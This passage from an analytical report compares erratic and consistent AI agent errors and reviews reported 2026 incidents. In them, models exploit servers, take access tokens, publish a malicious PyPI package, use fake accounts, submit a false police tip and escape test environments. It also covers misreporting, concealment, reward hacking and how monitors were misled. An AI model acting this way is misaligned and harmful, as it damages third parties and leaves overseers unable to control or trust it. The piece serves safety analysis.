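Real slips are often not independent. Suppose one task in 1,000 contains something misleading, such as two suppliers with almost the same name, and the erratic agent gets half its steps wrong in such a task. Its overall error rate barely changes, but its chance of making all five wrong steps in some task rises from one in ten million to about 3%, above the consistent agent's 1%. If many companies use copies of the same model, the same misleading detail can mislead every copy.

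An agent can also start misbehaving at random but then follow through consistently. If it has a 1% chance of starting a theft in each task and finishes every theft it starts, it will almost certainly steal at some point in 1,000 tasks, however many steps the theft takes.

A capable agent may correct its own slips, but this makes it safer only if its goal is harmless. If the erratic agent catches nine slips in ten, its chance of wiping any records falls to 63%. But suppose an agent has a five-step plan to embezzle money, and each step works 80% of the time. The whole plan then works 33% of the time. Catching and repairing nine failures in ten raises this to 90%.

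Some steps also can't be undone. If backups can restore 99% of wiped records, the erratic agent's chance of doing lasting damage falls to 9.5%. Backups help less against theft, because the money is gone and the log has been altered, so people may not look for it.

### Is an erratic agent the better problem to have?

Sohl-Dickstein, who proposed the hot mess theory, thought that AI failures would probably resemble industrial accidents, which he considered better than a machine that relentlessly pursues the wrong goal. If models are incoherent, people will see it at every stage of development, but a very coherent model with a slightly wrong goal might seem cooperative until that goal conflicted with human interests.

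The bookkeeper example gives this some support. An inspector who watches 300 of the erratic agent's steps has a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. But if the consistent agent has a harmful goal and no opportunity to act on it, the inspector could watch it for years without detecting the goal.

Critics replied that a system's influence over its surroundings matters more than its consistency. People are inconsistent too, they argued, yet they dominate every other species. An amoeba arguably behaves more consistently than a person, but people kill amoebas whenever they clean a floor, usually without knowing it. The survey ranked the US Congress near the bottom for coherence, yet it still passes laws that bind the whole country.

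Simple arithmetic supports the critics when harm builds up gradually. The five-step theft fails if even one step goes right, but many kinds of harm don't require every step to go wrong. An agent that moves towards a goal in 51% of its steps and away from it in 49% will be 200 steps closer, on average, after 10,000 steps, and has about a 98% chance of having made some progress. Someone who watched only a few dozen steps couldn't tell this drift from chance.

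The critics also expect competition to make agents more coherent, as in the argument for convergent rationality, but incoherent agents could still do harm in the meantime.

The comparison with other species shows that a powerful agent can be inconsistent and still dangerous. Consistency could still matter for AI systems, though. Amoebas can't inspect people, correct them or switch them off, but people can do all three to an AI system, at least for now, and frequent small errors give people more warning.

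*Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) argues that people should stop expecting perfect behaviour from AI agents with general intelligence. Minai defines bounded alignment, by analogy with bounded rationality, as behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, even if it is not optimal. People expect about the same from well-behaved humans and trained animals. Minai thinks nothing better is possible because an agent needs autonomy, creativity and flexibility to be useful in a complicated world, and those qualities also enable it to deceive, disobey and cause harm.

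This seems realistic, but "almost always acceptable" is a weak standard for a system with many copies. An agent that behaves unacceptably in one task out of a million will do so 1,000 times in a billion tasks. The standard also doesn't distinguish between the two bookkeepers, since each goes wrong 1% of the time on average. Copies of a model are likely to share the same fault, whereas one human employee's dishonesty is little evidence that the next is dishonest.

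### Slips and workarounds on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases where Claude models did things on real websites that they should not have done. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

Some of the cases look like slips. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that an unreleased research model submitted a real government form because its practice copy failed to load or because it closed the copy by accident. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission, but made several submissions because it expected another confirmation page. It repeated the same mistake, so even this error was not entirely random.

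Other incidents look like attempts to complete the task the model had been given. When a university's analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the university's server and used it to run the calculations there. Claude Mythos 5 took access tokens from the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to reach data that normally required a fee. Several models used link-shortening services to get around a length limit in their web tools. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", which the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) explains as working around a restriction instead of stopping when a task can't be completed as given.

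The false police tip is harder to classify. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was following instructions to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it filled in the tip form and wrote that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page didn't describe a suspect. The model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms.

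Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, which fits an error that needed only one wrong step. But the public accounts describe a single submission and don't report any repeats of the task, so the tip could be a rare slip or what the model would usually do with those instructions. The case also weakens the argument that erratic behaviour is easy to see, because Anthropic didn't find the submission until September 28. The police called the delay unacceptable.

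### Attacks during security tests

The best evidence comes from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve secret data. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that three models had broken into real organisations' systems during such exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

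In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook the same real company for its fictional target because their names were nearly identical. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it. The misleading supplier names could cause the same kind of shared error.

Claude Mythos 5 behaved in a much more directed way. It decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software, so that its target would install it. Opening an account required an email address, so it tried many providers, looked for a phone number to register with, and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. It published the package after well over 1,000 actions, and 15 outside systems installed it. Independent errors would almost never produce such a sequence of actions.

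In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had apparently believed that everything they reached was part of the exercise. It withdrew that judgement in a September assessment, after researchers had gone back to particular points in the records, changed what the model saw and let it continue.

The researchers found that Mythos 5's stated beliefs had little effect on what it did. When it was about to commit to the PyPI plan, adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of continuations in which it said the internet was real, or might be, from 11% to 88%. It acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time with or without that evidence. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet always stopped it from uploading the package by that route. When the researchers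 showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the preceding history, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion after only about 1% of its actions.

The internal research model stopped its attack once it identified the target as real, which had seemed more reassuring. But this good behaviour seems to have been random, because the model stopped only about 5.5% of the time when the researchers re-ran it from that point.

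Anthropic found no sign that the models were pursuing anything except the assigned exercise. Their behavior differs from what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment, in which a model acts on its own motives against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model.

Mythos 5 also misbehaved in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Whether the model would misbehave in any single run was unpredictable, but it was following a plan when it used several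 false identities to persuade one person.

In July, OpenAI's models also escaped a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The escape looks purposeful, but an account of it doesn't establish how often the models would do it again.

### Cases with less evidence

OpenAI decided in September not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking. These sound like consistent faults. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks. This is the trade-off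 Minai describes, since a model that gives up less easily may also be less likely to stop at a boundary.

The public evidence doesn't show which kind of error does more harm. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the original report didn't identify those evaluations. Without knowing the tests or failure rates, outsiders can't tell whether Astra misreported its work in most runs or in a few.

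METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25, the agent exceeded its task and took steps to conceal something. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. The list can't show whether directed failures are more common than erratic ones, because METR looked for deliberate misconduct and chose the most interesting examples from its own tests. The list also depends on companies to notice and report what their agents do.

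### Matching the safeguard to the error

The bookkeeping model gives a rough idea of which safeguards suit which error. The table shows the chance of at least one harmful outcome in 1,000 tasks, where the harm is a wiped record for the erratic agent and a theft for the consistent one.

| Safeguard | Erratic agent, one wrong step | Consistent agent, five wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.996% | 1% |
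| Majority vote of three copies | 26% | 1% |
| Majority vote of five copies | 1% | 1% |
| Backups that restore 99% of records | 9.5% | 1% |
| Training that removes nine in ten harmful goals | 99.996% | 0.1% |
| Independent filter that blocks 90% of wrong steps | 63% | 0.01% |

Repeated sampling and voting work well against independent errors, but copies with the same harmful goal will all vote for the theft. Voting can also remove good behaviour. If several re-runs of the internal research model had voted on whether to stop the attack, the majority would almost certainly have chosen to continue.

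Making actions reversible helps most with slips. A practice copy of a form, or a delay before a submission takes effect, gives someone time to catch a mistake. Neither safeguard protects against an agent that works around it, so the agent must not be able to remove it.

Clear limits help when the agent has misunderstood its task. In re-runs of the Opus 4.7 attack, the model interacted with the real company's site in about 69% of cases. A notice on the site that access wasn't permitted cut this to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it could touch, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% if the model had taken three turns since the reminder. A long task may therefore need a reminder before each risky step.

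A filter that checks every action works particularly well against long plans, because the agent has to get past it several times. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Repeated checks help only if the filter's errors are independent of the agent's. One monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed the PyPI attack, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Once an agent's explanation has misled the monitor, checking more steps adds no protection.

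The most direct way to fix a consistent fault in a model is to change its training. A Japanese news report, @IT's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its real training environments that allowed reward hacking. In simulations, the model then tried to escape its test environment, attack other organisations' systems and alter its own reward function. It had not behaved as dangerously before this training. Anthropic had also found reward hacking, broken tasks or other faults in more than 10% of its training environments. Repairing those environments should reduce errors shared by every copy of a model, though Anthropic couldn't trace Mythos 5's biased reasoning to a single cause.

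Newer models seem to behave better. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise that they are being tested. If recognition is the reason, 30% may underestimate how often they would take such actions when they believed the situation was real.
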